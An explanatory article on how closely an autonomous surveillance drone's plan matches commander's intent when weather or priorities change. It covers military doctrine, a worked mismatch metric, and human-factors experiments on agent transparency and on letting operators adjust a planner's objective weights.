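# How well an autonomous surveillance drone's plan matches its commander's intent when conditions change

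## What commander's intent is and how a drone's plan can depart from it

Commander's intent is a short statement, usually part of a military order, of an operation's purpose and the situation the commander wants at the end. It lets subordinates keep working toward that result when their original plan no longer fits. An autonomous surveillance drone, which flies its route and points its cameras for long stretches without a person steering, also starts with a plan. A plan that suits the commander's purpose in clear weather with a working radio can serve it badly in fog or after the commander's priorities change, and the drone may keep following it.

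### Intent, orders, plans and rules

Armed forces differ slightly over what goes into a statement of commander's intent. The U.S. Army's command and control manual, *ADP 6-0* (2019), lists the purpose of the operation, the key tasks and the end state. The purpose is the wider reason for the operation, in relation to what the headquarters above is trying to do. Key tasks are the significant things the whole force must do to reach the end state, such as controlling a piece of ground. The end state describes how the enemy, the terrain, the civilians and the friendly force should stand when the operation is over. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) prescribes no format and gives purpose and objectives as the generally accepted content.

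Marine Corps sources differ on whether intent includes the "method", or how the commander expects to reach the end state. The Marine Corps Association's *Commander's Intent*, an article on drafting the statement, lets a commander refine the intent by describing the method, though it treats the purpose as the part that endures while tasks change. The U.S. Marine Corps' *Marine Corps Planning Process*, an older planning manual, defines intent as the purpose plus an idea of the end state and treats method as separate guidance that may be temporary.

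Whether method belongs to the intent matters because a drone's plan is nearly all method. A drone that leaves its route has departed from the intent if method is part of it, but may be doing what the intent calls for if method is only temporary guidance. Some evidence supports the second view. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017), a review for the US Army Research Laboratory, describes an experiment in which Winner and colleagues compared intent statements that prescribed specific courses of action with statements that listed priorities, such as risk and cost, for choosing among courses of action. People who got the priorities agreed more on what the commander meant and adapted better.

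Intent is also easy to confuse with orders and plans. Suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy convoy is coming through a mountain pass, early enough to warn a battalion on the far side. That is the intent. The order is the instruction to the drone unit to watch the pass from six until noon and report to the battalion. In the U.S. Army, an order follows a fixed five-paragraph layout that includes the intent. The plan is the method for doing the job, here a flight along a ridge above the pass. Plans and orders overlap, since in NATO usage an operation plan becomes the operation order once a commander puts it into effect.

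Rules of engagement are also distinct from commander's intent. They define what a force may, must and must not do, especially when and how it may use force. NATO's rules also cover behaviour that others could see as provocative, so even an unarmed surveillance flight along a tense border might fall under them. Commanders can write and revise their own intent, but they can only request changes to these rules, which are authorised by the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's political body.

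### Why intent matters most when the plan fails

Under mission command, commanders tell subordinates what they want achieved and why, and let them decide much of how to do it. This makes an intent statement necessary. The U.S. Army traces mission command to the Prussian general staff under Helmuth von Moltke, who held that no plan extends with any certainty beyond the first encounter with the enemy's main force. Commanders delegate mainly because no single person knows enough, or can decide fast enough, to run a battle from the centre, and the subordinate on the spot often sees the situation better.

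In return, the manual requires subordinates to exercise disciplined initiative. They follow the plan until they realise it no longer suits the situation, then act on their own to reach the commander's end state, and report when they can. If there is time and the radio works, they first tell the commander what they propose. If they cannot reach the commander, they must depart from orders that no longer make sense, provided they stay within the intent. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) extends this expectation to an autonomous ground vehicle in a fictional evacuation.

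The manual's example is the American parachute assault on Sicily in July 1943. Winds of up to 40 knots scattered 3,400 paratroopers far from their drop zones, so the plan no longer worked. But their purpose, to form a buffer ahead of a landing from the sea, had not changed. Small groups cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked nearby enemy positions, and the defenders' highest estimate of the attacking force was ten times its actual size. If the paratroopers had insisted on assembling at their drop zones first, they would have followed the plan at the expense of the commander's intent.

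That example shows initiative in a good light, but initiative can also go wrong. NATO warns that units acting autonomously without a full picture of the situation can fire on their own side. The U.S. Army wants tighter control where several units must act in close sequence, and it asks subordinates to weigh the benefit of a departure against the risk of disrupting coordination with the rest of the operation.

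People also often misjudge intent. Holder recounts a field experiment by Shattuck in which battalion commanders wrote orders with intent statements, and their company commanders wrote their own orders from them. The company commanders then received two situation reports. In the first, the company could no longer carry out its specific mission but could still achieve the higher purpose. In the second, the company had finished easily and early and had to decide what to do next. The battalion commanders judged that 17 of the 32 responses matched their intent, but on closer inspection 6 of those 17 were not very good matches. The length of time the officers had worked together made no significant difference, and some pairs disagreed about the meaning of words like "delay". Since these were trained officers who shared a doctrine and a language, there is little reason to expect a machine to do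 better from the intent statement alone.

The U.S. Army's Field Service Regulation of 1905 advised commanders to avoid detailed instructions, stress the objective, and leave the means open when orders would take a long time to arrive and the situation might change on the way. The same conditions apply to a drone out of radio contact, but it usually carries detailed instructions.

### What the drone carries instead

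The default plan is the one a drone or its planning software produces or follows if no person intervenes. For a surveillance flight, it has roughly four parts.

The plan starts with the route, a series of waypoints with heights and times. Next, the sensor tasks set where the cameras look, in what search pattern, and for how long at each place. They may also set a confidence threshold, such as Holder's example of how sure a robot must be, 70 or 90 per cent, that a building or alley is clear before it moves on. Reporting instructions set what triggers a report, who receives it, and whether its form suits that reader, for example a grid reference or "above to your 3 o'clock". The plan ends with preset responses, which the drone carries out by itself if fuel runs low or the radio link drops.

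A drone that is out of contact with its commander relies on preset responses in place of new orders. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), which proposes turning military orders into machine-enforced legal instruments, describes a fictional search-and-rescue drone in alpine terrain. While the drone is out of contact, its authority to fly the mission expires at limits set in the mission plan. If headquarters revokes the mission during that time, the revocation takes effect only when the link returns, and until then the drone follows the instructions it was given before take-off.

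An operator can draw a drone's route by hand, but software increasingly turns a looser instruction into a flyable path. *UAVs Meet Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of such systems, describes one called SketchPlan that converts a person's sketch into a three-dimensional path and checks it for collisions. Another, VLM-RRT, uses a model that handles both images and language to steer a geometric search toward promising areas, again with a collision check. A third derives rough spatial guidance from a large general-purpose model and then refines the waypoints. In all three systems, one stage works out where the drone should go, and a later stage makes sure that it can physically go there. The later stage cannot detect a mistake about purpose, so a route that watches the wrong valley can still pass a collision check.

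Planning software that compares several candidate plans scores them with a formula called the objective function. This is usually a weighted sum of goals such as area covered and fuel saved, and the weights express how much of one goal is worth giving up for another. Barnes, Lakhmani and colleagues (2019), in *Issues in Human‒Agent Communication*, point out that such a system works from a formal model, such as a set of if–then rules or an optimisation procedure. Its decisions tend to be exact, but their quality depends on whether the model suits the problem and on the system's limited knowledge of the real world. Even an exact calculation can produce a plan that departs from the commander's intent if priorities have changed since the weights were set.

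### How much an instruction leaves unstated

How far a plan can stray from the commander's intent depends partly on how the human gave the instruction. Holder sorts instructions to military robots, including drones, into seven types, ordered mainly by how much interpretation and unstated knowledge they need. The scheme covers spoken commands, but most of it also applies to other ways of tasking a drone.

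| Type | Example | What the robot needs beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic command | Go to Waypoint 1 and watch | A list of commands, a planned route, a map reference |
| 2. Ambiguous reference | Go behind the parked car | Object recognition, and a way to settle whose "behind" |
| 3. Performance condition | Go there undetected | Reasoning about terrain and lines of sight |
| 4. Determine tasking | Search the buildings in an area for threats | What counts as a threat, where to look, how long to stay |
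| 5. Adaptation from the goal | Break off to track a newly found high-value target | A ranking of tasks, the stages of the mission, the end state |
| 6. Several humans | Support a whole team that gives input at once | Who does what, and whose input comes first |
| 7. No consistent human input | Choose tasks alone to support a mission | Goals and an end state much like commander's intent, and a model of risks and rewards |

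In the first three types, the human tells the robot exactly what to do but leaves it some freedom in how to do it. Holder argues that intent is not really tested until the fourth type, where the robot must act beyond the information in the task. Holder concedes that the sixth type doesn't fit the series well, because a robot that answers to several people can also belong to any of the other types.

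The ordering rests on a distinction that Holder takes from Canadian research on command. Explicit intent is whatever is put into words in orders and standing procedures. Implicit intent consists of the expectations, beliefs and values that people pick up through shared experience and rarely mention. The less implicit intent two parties share, the more explicit intent they need. A commander's appetite for risk is an example of implicit intent. Nobody writes it in the order, but officers who have served under the commander for a year may have a fair idea of it.

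In 2017, Holder did not expect robots to use much implicit knowledge in the near term, and recommended writing what they needed into rules, such as always giving priority to casualties. The language-driven planners of 2026 have a good deal of general knowledge, but somebody still has to tell them how much risk a particular commander will accept at a given time.

### Measuring the gap

"The plan no longer serves the intent" is vague, and a more exact version is possible. Let V be the value of a plan by the commander's own current priorities, in the conditions that actually hold. Then

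mismatch = V(best available plan) − V(default plan).

The mismatch is zero when the default plan is the best one available. It cannot be negative, because the default is itself one of the available plans. Plans that the rules of engagement forbid do not count as available, however well they would score. A drone with zero mismatch can still fail, because every available plan may be poor, or because bad luck may make it miss the convoy even on the best route.

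Mismatch is narrower than the usual meaning of alignment in military AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) defines alignment as the degree to which a system's objectives, behaviour and outputs agree with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that human commanders set. Mismatch is a numerical measure of the loss from one plan on one occasion.

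A drone's plan can depart from its commander's intent in three ways. Under *changed conditions*, the commander still wants the same thing, but weather, terrain, threats or the state of the radio link have changed what the drone must do to achieve it. Under *changed priorities*, the commander now wants something different, but the drone has not received the new priorities. Under *misread conditions*, the drone or its operator has assessed the situation incorrectly.

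### The ridge and the valley

In the invented example of the convoy in the mountain pass, the drone now has two possible routes. The ridge route gives it a long view, which helps a lot in clear air but little in fog. The valley route gives it a shorter view but keeps it close to the road. "Exposure" is the chance that the enemy notices the drone. All the numbers are made up.

| Route | Chance of spotting the convoy, clear air | Chance of spotting the convoy, fog | Exposure |
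|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Valley | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.1 |

Suppose first that the commander cares only about spotting the convoy and the drone always takes the ridge. In clear air the drone loses nothing, because the ridge is the better route. In fog the ridge scores 0.3 and the valley would have scored 0.55, so the mismatch is 0.25. This is a case of changed conditions, because only the weather changed and the commander's intent stayed the same.

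The commander's intent can also change while the air stays clear, perhaps because an enemy who notices the drone would reroute the convoy. The commander now scores a plan as the chance of detection minus 2 times the exposure. The ridge scores 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and the valley scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so a drone that still flies the ridge has a mismatch of 0.3. Its sensors could not detect this mismatch, because its route, its cameras and the weather are all exactly as its planners expected.

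In clear air, the two routes tie at 0.5 each when the weight is exactly 1. The ridge is better at lower weights and the valley at higher ones, so the weight of 2 favors the valley. The drone therefore needs to know only whether the commander's priorities put the weight above or below 1, but commanders tend to leave that sort of thing unstated.

The two causes can occur together, and the resulting mismatch is then not simply the sum of the separate ones. In fog, with the new scoring, the ridge scores 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 and the valley scores 0.55 − 0.2 = 0.35. The mismatch is 0.85, well above the sum of the separate mismatches, 0.25 + 0.3 = 0.55. The ridge's extra exposure lowers its score by 0.6 relative to the valley in any weather. In clear air, the ridge's better view offsets half of that. In fog, the ridge has poorer detection than the valley, which adds 0.25 to the full 0.6.

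A drone can follow the right rule and still depart from its commander's intent if the weather report it relies on is wrong. For the earlier commander who cares only about detection, the right rule is to take the ridge in clear air and the valley in fog. If the drone receives a report of clear air when the pass is full of fog, it takes the ridge, and the mismatch is 0.25. If it receives a report of fog when the air is clear, it takes the valley, and the mismatch is 0.3.

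A drone can choose the best plan given the forecast and still have a mismatch. If the chance of fog is p, the drone spots the convoy with probability 0.9 − 0.6p from the ridge and 0.6 − 0.05p from the valley, so the ridge is better until p reaches about 0.55. At a 50% chance of fog, the ridge is the right choice, with a probability of 0.6 compared with 0.575 for the valley. If the fog then comes, the mismatch is still 0.25. A positive mismatch shows that a better plan existed for the actual conditions, but it may be nobody's fault that the drone was not flying it.

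The causes need different fixes. A drone can in principle detect fog and replan by itself. A wrong weather report needs a second source of information. New priorities have to come from a person, and Barnes and colleagues describe two ways to pass them on. In their example, a planner has sent a ground robot to watch a bridge, but the robot falls behind schedule as the need to watch the bridge grows more urgent. The operator can raise the weight on timeliness and review the resulting plan, or propose a different plan, such as redirecting an unmanned aircraft, and have the software work out the consequences. A planner that had the commander's priorities wrong from the start needs the same correction.

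It can be hard to tell from a drone's movements which repair it needs. Suppose the drone leaves the ridge and drops into the valley. It may have met real fog, it may have a faulty sensor, or its software may have given exposure a weight the commander never intended. The track on the map is the same in each case. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) raises this problem for software that reorders priorities across several levels of command, where a change that follows from new intelligence looks the same as one that follows from misreading the commander's intent. Each reordering also gives new tasks to the units below, so the uncertainty spreads to them, and the commander can no longer tell which assumptions the system is using.

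## Choosing between an agent's two plans when the commander's instructions have changed

A commander's new instructions can reach a drone's operator without reaching the planning software. The operator then has to notice that the recommended plan serves the commander's old priorities. Researchers under IMPACT, a US Department of Defense project on managing several unmanned vehicles at once, studied whether people choose better in this situation when the software shows how it reached its plan.

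### Accepting plan A or switching to plan B

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (2016), Mercado, Rupp and colleagues had college students defend a simulated military base with six unmanned vehicles, two each in the air, on the ground and on the water. For every mission, a software agent, a program that pursues goals with some independence, recommended plan A and offered plan B as a backup. The student could accept A or switch to B. Before each mission, the student received four short messages, such as patrol reports, vehicle updates and notes from the commander. Two of the four were relevant to the choice.

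Plan B was better in three of every eight missions because the messages contained intelligence or instructions from the commander that the agent did not have. Someone who ignored the messages and always accepted plan A would have been right 62.5% of the time, so an operator is useful only if they are right more often than that.

New instructions change the priorities, and new intelligence means that the agent has misread conditions. In both cases, plan A is the default and has a positive mismatch that only the operator can catch. The operator can fail by accepting A when B is better (over-reliance) or by switching to B when A is better (wrongful rejection). A display that makes people more suspicious of the agent could reduce over-reliance but increase wrongful rejection by the same amount, so a useful test has to measure both.

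### What the agent put on the screen

The researchers varied the agent's transparency in steps taken from the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. It is based on the engineer Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which people perceive what is around them, work out what it means and project what will happen next. The model describes what a machine should display to help its operator perceive, understand and predict the machine's own behavior.

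*The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department's research arm, reproduces screen text from a follow-up experiment. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues later published the experiment in full as *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance* (2020). The mission in the screen text is to search for a man. Hawk is an aircraft, and Panther is a ground vehicle.

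| Level | What the operator learns | Content of the screen, paraphrased |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Current plan | What the agent intends to do | A map of the vehicles and their proposed routes |
| 2. Reasoning | Why it chose this plan | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, Panther can avoid pedestrians, and both suit a search in poor visibility |
| 3. Predicted outcome | What should happen | Hawk should arrive first, and Panther should make good time on the base road |
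| Uncertainty | What the agent does not know | The search could take any length of time, and the plan assumes a short one |

Uncertainty is part of level 3 in the original model, but the follow-up experiment displayed it separately. At level 2, the screen also showed how much weight the agent gave to time, fuel, vehicle capability and sensor coverage.

Those weights are especially useful when priorities have changed. Suppose the drone in the mountain pass recommends the ridge and offers the valley as plan B, just after the commander has told the operator that staying unseen now matters more. A map of the two routes doesn't show which factors the drone considered. If the screen shows that the drone scored the routes on detection alone, the operator can see that it left out staying unseen. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018), a review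 of research using the model, describes a similar case in which an agent plans around three constraints and the operator knows from an intelligence report that one of them no longer matters. Unless the agent shows its reasoning, the operator may not realise that this constraint is making the plan worse.

Chen and colleagues thought that an operator in a hurry might need only the current plan and its predicted outcome. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this. Showing only those two looks like a poor choice when the commander's priorities have changed, because it leaves out the level of information where an operator could see that the agent's priorities are outdated.

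### How often the students chose correctly

Each student in Mercado's experiment completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. The lowest level showed only the plan, the middle one added reasoning, and the highest added predictions and their uncertainty. Bhaskara reports the success rates for the upper two levels and the gain from each level to the next. The plan-only rates and overall scores below are calculated from those figures.

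| Display | Accepted A when A was better | Chose B when B was better | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasoning | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasoning, predictions and uncertainty | 89% | 81% | 86% |
| Always accepting A | 100% | 0% | 62.5% |

With only the plan on the screen, the students did slightly better than someone who never read the messages. They rejected just over half of the bad recommendations but also about a quarter of the good ones. Seeing the agent's reasoning helped in both kinds of mission. Adding predictions and uncertainty statements in the fullest display hardly changed how often students accepted a good plan, but it cut over-reliance from 33% to 19%. Bhaskara credits the uncertainty statements, such as a note that fog might affect speed in unknown ways, with prompting students to question the agent. The experiment cannot separate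 their effect from that of the predictions, since both appeared together.

These rates also show when an operator's veto is worth having. Let q be the share of missions in which B is better, h the rate at which the operator accepts good plans, and c the rate at which the operator rejects bad ones. Always accepting A succeeds in a share 1 − q of missions, and the operator succeeds in h(1 − q) + cq. The operator does better when

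q > (1 − h) / (1 − h + c).

That threshold is about 0.30 with the plan-only display and about 0.12 with the fullest display. The experiment's q of 0.375 was above both. If the agent had been wrong in only one mission in five, students with the plan-only display would have done worse than no operator, while those with the fullest display would still have helped.

The calculation assumes that h and c stay the same as the agent improves, which is doubtful. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, note that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when something is wrong. The calculation also counts all errors equally, although missing a convoy may be far worse than flying a slightly slower route.

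In Mercado's experiment, the students made better choices with the fuller displays and took no longer to decide. Neither their own ratings nor objective measures showed a higher workload. They also trusted the agent's suggestions more with the fullest display than with the least detailed one, even though the agent was wrong equally often with both.

### The follow-up experiment

Stowers and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 53 students and a redesigned screen, which moved the explanations to a separate area below the map. The students again performed best with the most information, and their perceived workload did not rise significantly. But this time they took longer to decide, probably because they had more to read. Stowers and colleagues call the delay small, but it could still matter to an operator who has seconds to redirect a drone before a vehicle leaves its view.

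Accounts of the follow-up differ on its lowest level of transparency. The journal abstract describes a display that showed only the plan, while Bhaskara and the 2018 review describe one that already included the agent's reasoning. If the second account is right, the improvement came from adding predictions and uncertainty to an explanation the students already had, which would support the idea that reasoning alone is not enough.

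In the early report that Bhaskara reviewed, the display that added information about uncertainty helped students most, but they gave it their lowest usability ratings. They gave their highest to the version with predictions. A designer who relied on users' preferences might therefore remove the statements about uncertainty, which help operators reject a bad plan.

### How the agent words its messages

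An agent's tone, as well as the content of its explanations, can affect its operator. Wohleber, Stowers and colleagues (2017), in *Effects Of Agent Transparency And Communication Framing On Human-Agent Teaming*, studied the framing of an agent's messages and its level of transparency in mission planning. Critical framing improved operators' perception of the agent and their trust in it, whatever its level of transparency. The framing seemed to matter most when transparency was low.

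An operator can trust an agent more without making better choices. Suppose an agent criticises the plan that an operator has chosen after a change of orders. If the agent has received the new orders, it can usefully point out where the plan does not fit them. Otherwise, it would judge the plan by the old priorities. If the operator had correctly moved the drone from the ridge to the valley, the agent would object that the valley gives a poorer view. If criticism makes the agent more credible, it might talk the operator out of the right decision.

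### Why more information does not always help people reject a bad plan

Later research supports the general benefit of transparency but suggests that it may lead to over-reliance. Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military, and found promising effects on performance, without added workload, when people respond to an agent's proposals. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (2025) cites a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, but also made people depend more on the automation.

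Depending more on the agent helps when the agent is right. Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, tested what happens when it is wrong, with 73 students in one experiment and 88 in another. In each of 150 missions, the student chose between two unmanned vehicles. The better vehicle had the lower weighted score for travel time, fuel use and discoverability (how easily others could detect it). The screen showed the weights, which varied between missions, for example 80, 10 and 10% or 40, 40 and 20%. A program called the Recommender proposed one vehicle as plan A and was right 80% of the time. When it was wrong, it had overlooked a factor such as rain or miscalculated the factor's effect. The fuller display showed these calculations as bar graphs, so a careful student could spot the error.

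In the experiment with 73 students, the fuller display raised correct acceptances from 88% to 92% but did not significantly improve correct rejections, and the students became more inclined to agree with the Recommender. In the experiment with 88 students, correct acceptances also rose, and correct rejections did not reliably change. Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled these results with four earlier experiments by their group. Across all six, greater transparency improved overall accuracy because participants accepted good advice more often, not because they caught more of the bad advice.

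Mercado's students caught more bad plans when the agent showed them more information, and the difference from the Australian result may lie in the kind of error. The Recommender always weighted the commander's priorities correctly but misread conditions, and its errors appeared in the graphs meant to help students check it. Bhaskara notes that the information supporting the agent's explanation in Mercado's experiment was always accurate. Mercado's students had to compare a message with the agent's stated reasons, while the Australian students had to check the agent's arithmetic in 30 seconds or less. Mercado's agent was also wrong almost twice as often, which may have kept people alert. No experiment described here varied these differences separately, so the explanation remains a guess. If the kind of error is the reason, transparency is more useful for catching outdated priorities than for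 catching a faulty reading of the weather.

Tatasciore and colleagues also tried letting students decide when to see the fuller display, on the theory that people pay more attention to information they ask for. The students asked for it in about 41% of missions, mostly the ones they found difficult, and their choices did not improve. In the experiment with 88 students, 21 never asked for it. On-demand explanations are especially weak when priorities change, because a mission with outdated priorities may look easy and the user may not ask for an explanation.

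A single confidence rating is a poor substitute for an explanation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports a related experiment in which explanations improved people's choices between plans, but confidence information did not. When the agent reported low confidence, people rejected more bad plans but also more good ones. If an agent missed a change of orders, that change would not lower its reported confidence.

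Extra detail can undo the benefit of an explanation. The 2018 review describes experiments with RoboLeader, an agent that recommended route changes for a convoy. When participants knew little about the alternative route, a short reason such as dense fog ahead made them less complacent and improved their choices. When the agent also gave the age of the information, such as one hour, their performance fell back to about where it had been with no reason. The researchers suspected that people did not know how to interpret the time. This matters for changed orders because an operator would need the age of the agent's information to see that it predates the latest instructions.

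### What the laboratory made easier

The experimenters decided in advance which plan was right, and students reached that answer 81% of the time from a few short messages. This result cannot show how often an operator would choose the plan a real commander wants after a vague change of emphasis. Commanders and their subordinates often disagree about what fits the intent, as the company commanders in Shattuck's field experiment showed.

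The experiments also guaranteed that plan B was right whenever plan A was wrong. But a planner that has not been given the new priorities uses the old ones to produce both plans. In the mountain pass, it might offer a flight along the ridge as plan A and a slightly lower flight along the same ridge as plan B. An operator who rejected A would gain almost nothing, because neither plan uses the valley route.

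Trained operators might do better or worse than students. Practice seems to matter. In the Australian experiment with 88 students, the fuller display made no difference to accuracy in the first block of 50 missions but improved it in the last. This suggests experienced operators could get more from explanations than the averages indicate. But real operators have more to do at once, and Tatasciore and colleagues acknowledge that their task lacked the complexity of real vehicle management.

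### When the operator has missed the update too

In Mercado's experiment, the person always had the information the agent lacked. In the field, a message may arrive late or go to a different operator. If neither the operator nor the agent has received a new order, the agent's explanation cannot reveal it. The explanation may even make the old plan more convincing, because the reasoning is sound under the old priorities.

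Operators who have missed the update have no reason to think that plan A is wrong, so they would presumably reject it about as often as the students in Mercado's study rejected it when it was right, which was 24% of the time with the plan-only display and 11% with the fullest one.

| When B is better | Plan only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Operator has the update | 55% choose B | 81% choose B |
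| Operator has missed the update | 24% choose B | 11% choose B |

When plan B is better, the fullest display raises the rate of correct choices by 26 percentage points among operators who have the update and lowers it by 13 among those who don't. It therefore helps on average only if more than a third of operators have the update. Hiding the reasoning would still be a bad remedy, because uninformed operators who choose B are only guessing, and the same guesses are wrong when plan A is better.

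A more promising remedy is to show the operator which priorities the agent is using and when it received them. The RoboLeader result suggests that a timestamp alone would not be enough, so the screen might show that the agent received its priorities before take-off and has received no instructions since. The operator still could not tell whether A or B is better, but would have a reason to ask the commander before choosing.

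In Mercado's experiment, even an operator who had the update could do little with it except switch to Plan B. The 2018 review argues for two-way communication, so that the operator can also correct the agent. Otherwise the agent keeps its old priorities after the operator rejects its plan, and it may repeat the mistake in its next recommendation.

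## Adjusting a planner's priorities as the rules of engagement change

An operator could change the priorities in the planner's objective function instead of only rejecting plans that rest on outdated ones. *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm* (Clare, Cummings and colleagues, 2012) describes a test of this approach at MIT. People each supervised four simulated vehicles, in one mission with constant orders and one with changing orders.

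The idea came partly from complaints in an earlier trial. *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling* (Clare, 2010), a master's thesis on the same experiment, reports that the planner in that earlier trial frustrated about 35% of participants. One wrote that it "doesn't have same priorities I do".

### How the vehicles divide the work

The simulator, OPS-USERS, has a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an unmanned boat and an armed drone. The first three search for moving targets and follow the ones they find. The operator labels each target hostile, friendly or unknown, marks areas to search, and approves or refuses every weapon launch. The operator cannot send a particular vehicle to a particular place. Software on the ground proposes a set of tasks, and once the operator accepts the set, the vehicles divide the tasks among themselves by bidding.

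The bidding method, the consensus-based bundle algorithm, alternates between two stages. In the first, each vehicle adds tasks to its own list one at a time. Its bid for a task is the amount its plan's score would rise if it added that task at the best point along its route. A drone whose route already passes a harbour can bid high for a search there because the detour is short. In the second stage, the vehicles exchange bids with their neighbours in the radio network, and each task goes to the highest bidder. A vehicle that loses a task also drops every task it added afterwards, because it calculated those bids with the lost task in its plan. The stages repeat until no two vehicles hold the same task.

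A robot's bid reflects only the factors in its bidding formula. *Extending Consensus-based Task Allocation Algorithms with Bid Intercession to Foster Mixed-Initiative* (Guillet, Grand and colleagues, 2025) describes three robots bidding to deliver medical supplies after an earthquake. A ground robot bids 10 and two drones bid 8 and 6, so the ground robot wins. But the operator knows that the building is unstable and that a heavy robot could make it worse. The standard algorithm does not let the operator intervene in the bidding. Guillet and colleagues propose a version in which the operator can enter a bid of 11 for the drone that bid 6. The robots accept this bid in place of the drone's own because it has a higher priority level.

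When the commander's priorities change, changing the objective function works better than overriding a bid, because it affects every plan the software proposes afterwards instead of correcting one assignment. Bidding is more useful when conditions change, since the vehicles can swap tasks among themselves without waiting for the ground station, but they will divide up the tasks just as efficiently if the commander no longer wants them done.

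### Five quantities and their weights

The simulator's original objective function favoured plans that assigned many high-priority tasks and kept switching times short. For the experiment, the researchers built an adjustable function that scored plans on five quantities.

| Quantity | What happens when the operator selects it |
|---|---|
| Area coverage | The vehicles explore as much new ground as possible, ignore the operator's search areas and stop following known targets |
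| Search and loiter tasks | The vehicles search where the operator has asked, and the armed drone circles at chosen points |
| Target tracking | The plan assigns vehicles to follow as many known targets as possible |
| Hostile destruction | The plan sends the armed drone against hostile targets that another vehicle is tracking |
| Fuel efficiency | The vehicles travel more slowly and refuel less often |

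A selected quantity had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one a weight of 0.05. Hostile destruction had a weight of 0 when unselected, so that the planner would not plan strikes without the operator's permission. The researchers allowed only "on" and "off" because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value.

An invented example shows the effect. Suppose the planner is comparing three plans, and the operator has set no search or loiter tasks.

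| Plan | Area coverage | Target tracking | Hostile destruction | Fuel efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread out | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Follow closely | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Strike | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.3 |

If the operator selects only area coverage, spreading out scores 0.8 + 0.05 × (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.835. The same sum for other plans and selections gives these totals:

| Selected quantities | Spread out | Follow closely | Strike | Chosen plan |
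|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area coverage | 0.835 | 0.375 | 0.445 | Spread out |
| Target tracking | 0.36 | 0.945 | 0.635 | Follow closely |
| Tracking, fuel and destruction | 0.74 | 1.515 | 1.92 | Strike |

If the commander now wants tracking instead of coverage but the operator hasn't updated the planner's priorities, the planner will keep recommending that the vehicles spread out. If the second row represents the commander's new priorities, that plan is worth 0.36 and the best plan is worth 0.945, a mismatch of 0.585. The operator can remove the mismatch by changing one selection.

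The bottom row shows a weakness of on–off weights. One order in the experiment ranked tracking first, fuel second and destroying hostile targets third. An operator who selects all three gives them equal weight, and the strike plan scores highest. If the commander's ranking meant weights of, say, 1, 0.5 and 0.25, following closely would score 1.2 and the strike 1.0. The planner would then have chosen the wrong plan because the operator's selections left out the ranking.

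### Thirty operators and two missions

The 30 participants were mostly students, with an average age of 21, and only one had military experience. They were split into three groups of ten. One group had the original fixed objective, another could select one priority at a time, and the third could select any combination. Each person flew two 20-minute missions, with ten hidden targets in each.

In one mission, the orders were always to track every target found and destroy the hostile ones. In the other, new orders arrived every five minutes.

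| Time | Orders in the changing mission |
|---|---|
| Start | Cover as much area as possible to find new targets; tracking is low priority; destroy no hostile targets |
| 5 minutes | Search the two southern quadrants; second, track known targets; destroy no hostile targets |
| 10 minutes | Track all targets closely; second, save fuel; third, destroy hostile targets |
| 15 minutes | Destroy all hostile targets |

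The researchers called all of these rules of engagement, but the orders include two kinds of instruction. Covering area and saving fuel are priorities, which a planner can trade against each other. The ban on destroying targets is a limit, which the planner should not break for any amount of extra coverage.

The simulated sensors detected every target in view and raised no false alarms, which removed a common cause of misread conditions. *Mixed-initiative strategies for real-time scheduling of multiple unmanned vehicles* (Clare, Macbeth and Cummings, 2012) also reports outdoor flight tests of a shared scheduling system in an uncertain environment where vehicles could fail.

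### Similar performance, better awareness

Overall performance did not differ significantly between the groups. They covered similar areas, found similar numbers of targets and tracked them for similar shares of the time. The number of hostile targets destroyed also did not differ in the comparisons the researchers could make. The averages below come from the changing mission.

| Measure | Fixed objective | One priority | Any combination |
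|---|---|---|---|
| Area covered | 59.5% | 61.1% | 62.7% |
| Targets found | 90% | 91% | 89% |
| Targets found in the first five minutes, out of ten | 5.8 | 7.0 | 5.9 |
| Correct answers to questions about the mission | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Unknown targets correctly relabelled | 47% | 77% | 90% |
| Confidence in own plans, from 1 to 5 | 2.6 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Operators who destroyed a target during the ban | 0 | 3 | 0 |

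The combination group kept better track of the situation than the fixed group, answering more questions correctly and making better use of intelligence about which unknown targets were hostile or friendly. Clare and colleagues suggest that choosing goals kept these operators more involved in the mission. The combination group did not report a heavier workload, and in the changing mission it answered two timed questions faster than the fixed group. But the samples were small. Each person answered two questions per mission, so 95% and 70% represent 19 and 14 correct answers out of 20.

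The single-priority group found more targets in the first five minutes, when finding new targets was the main goal. One selection could express that order of priorities almost exactly. But the group did not cover significantly more area in those minutes, and it did no better at tracking between minutes 10 and 15, when tracking was the top priority.

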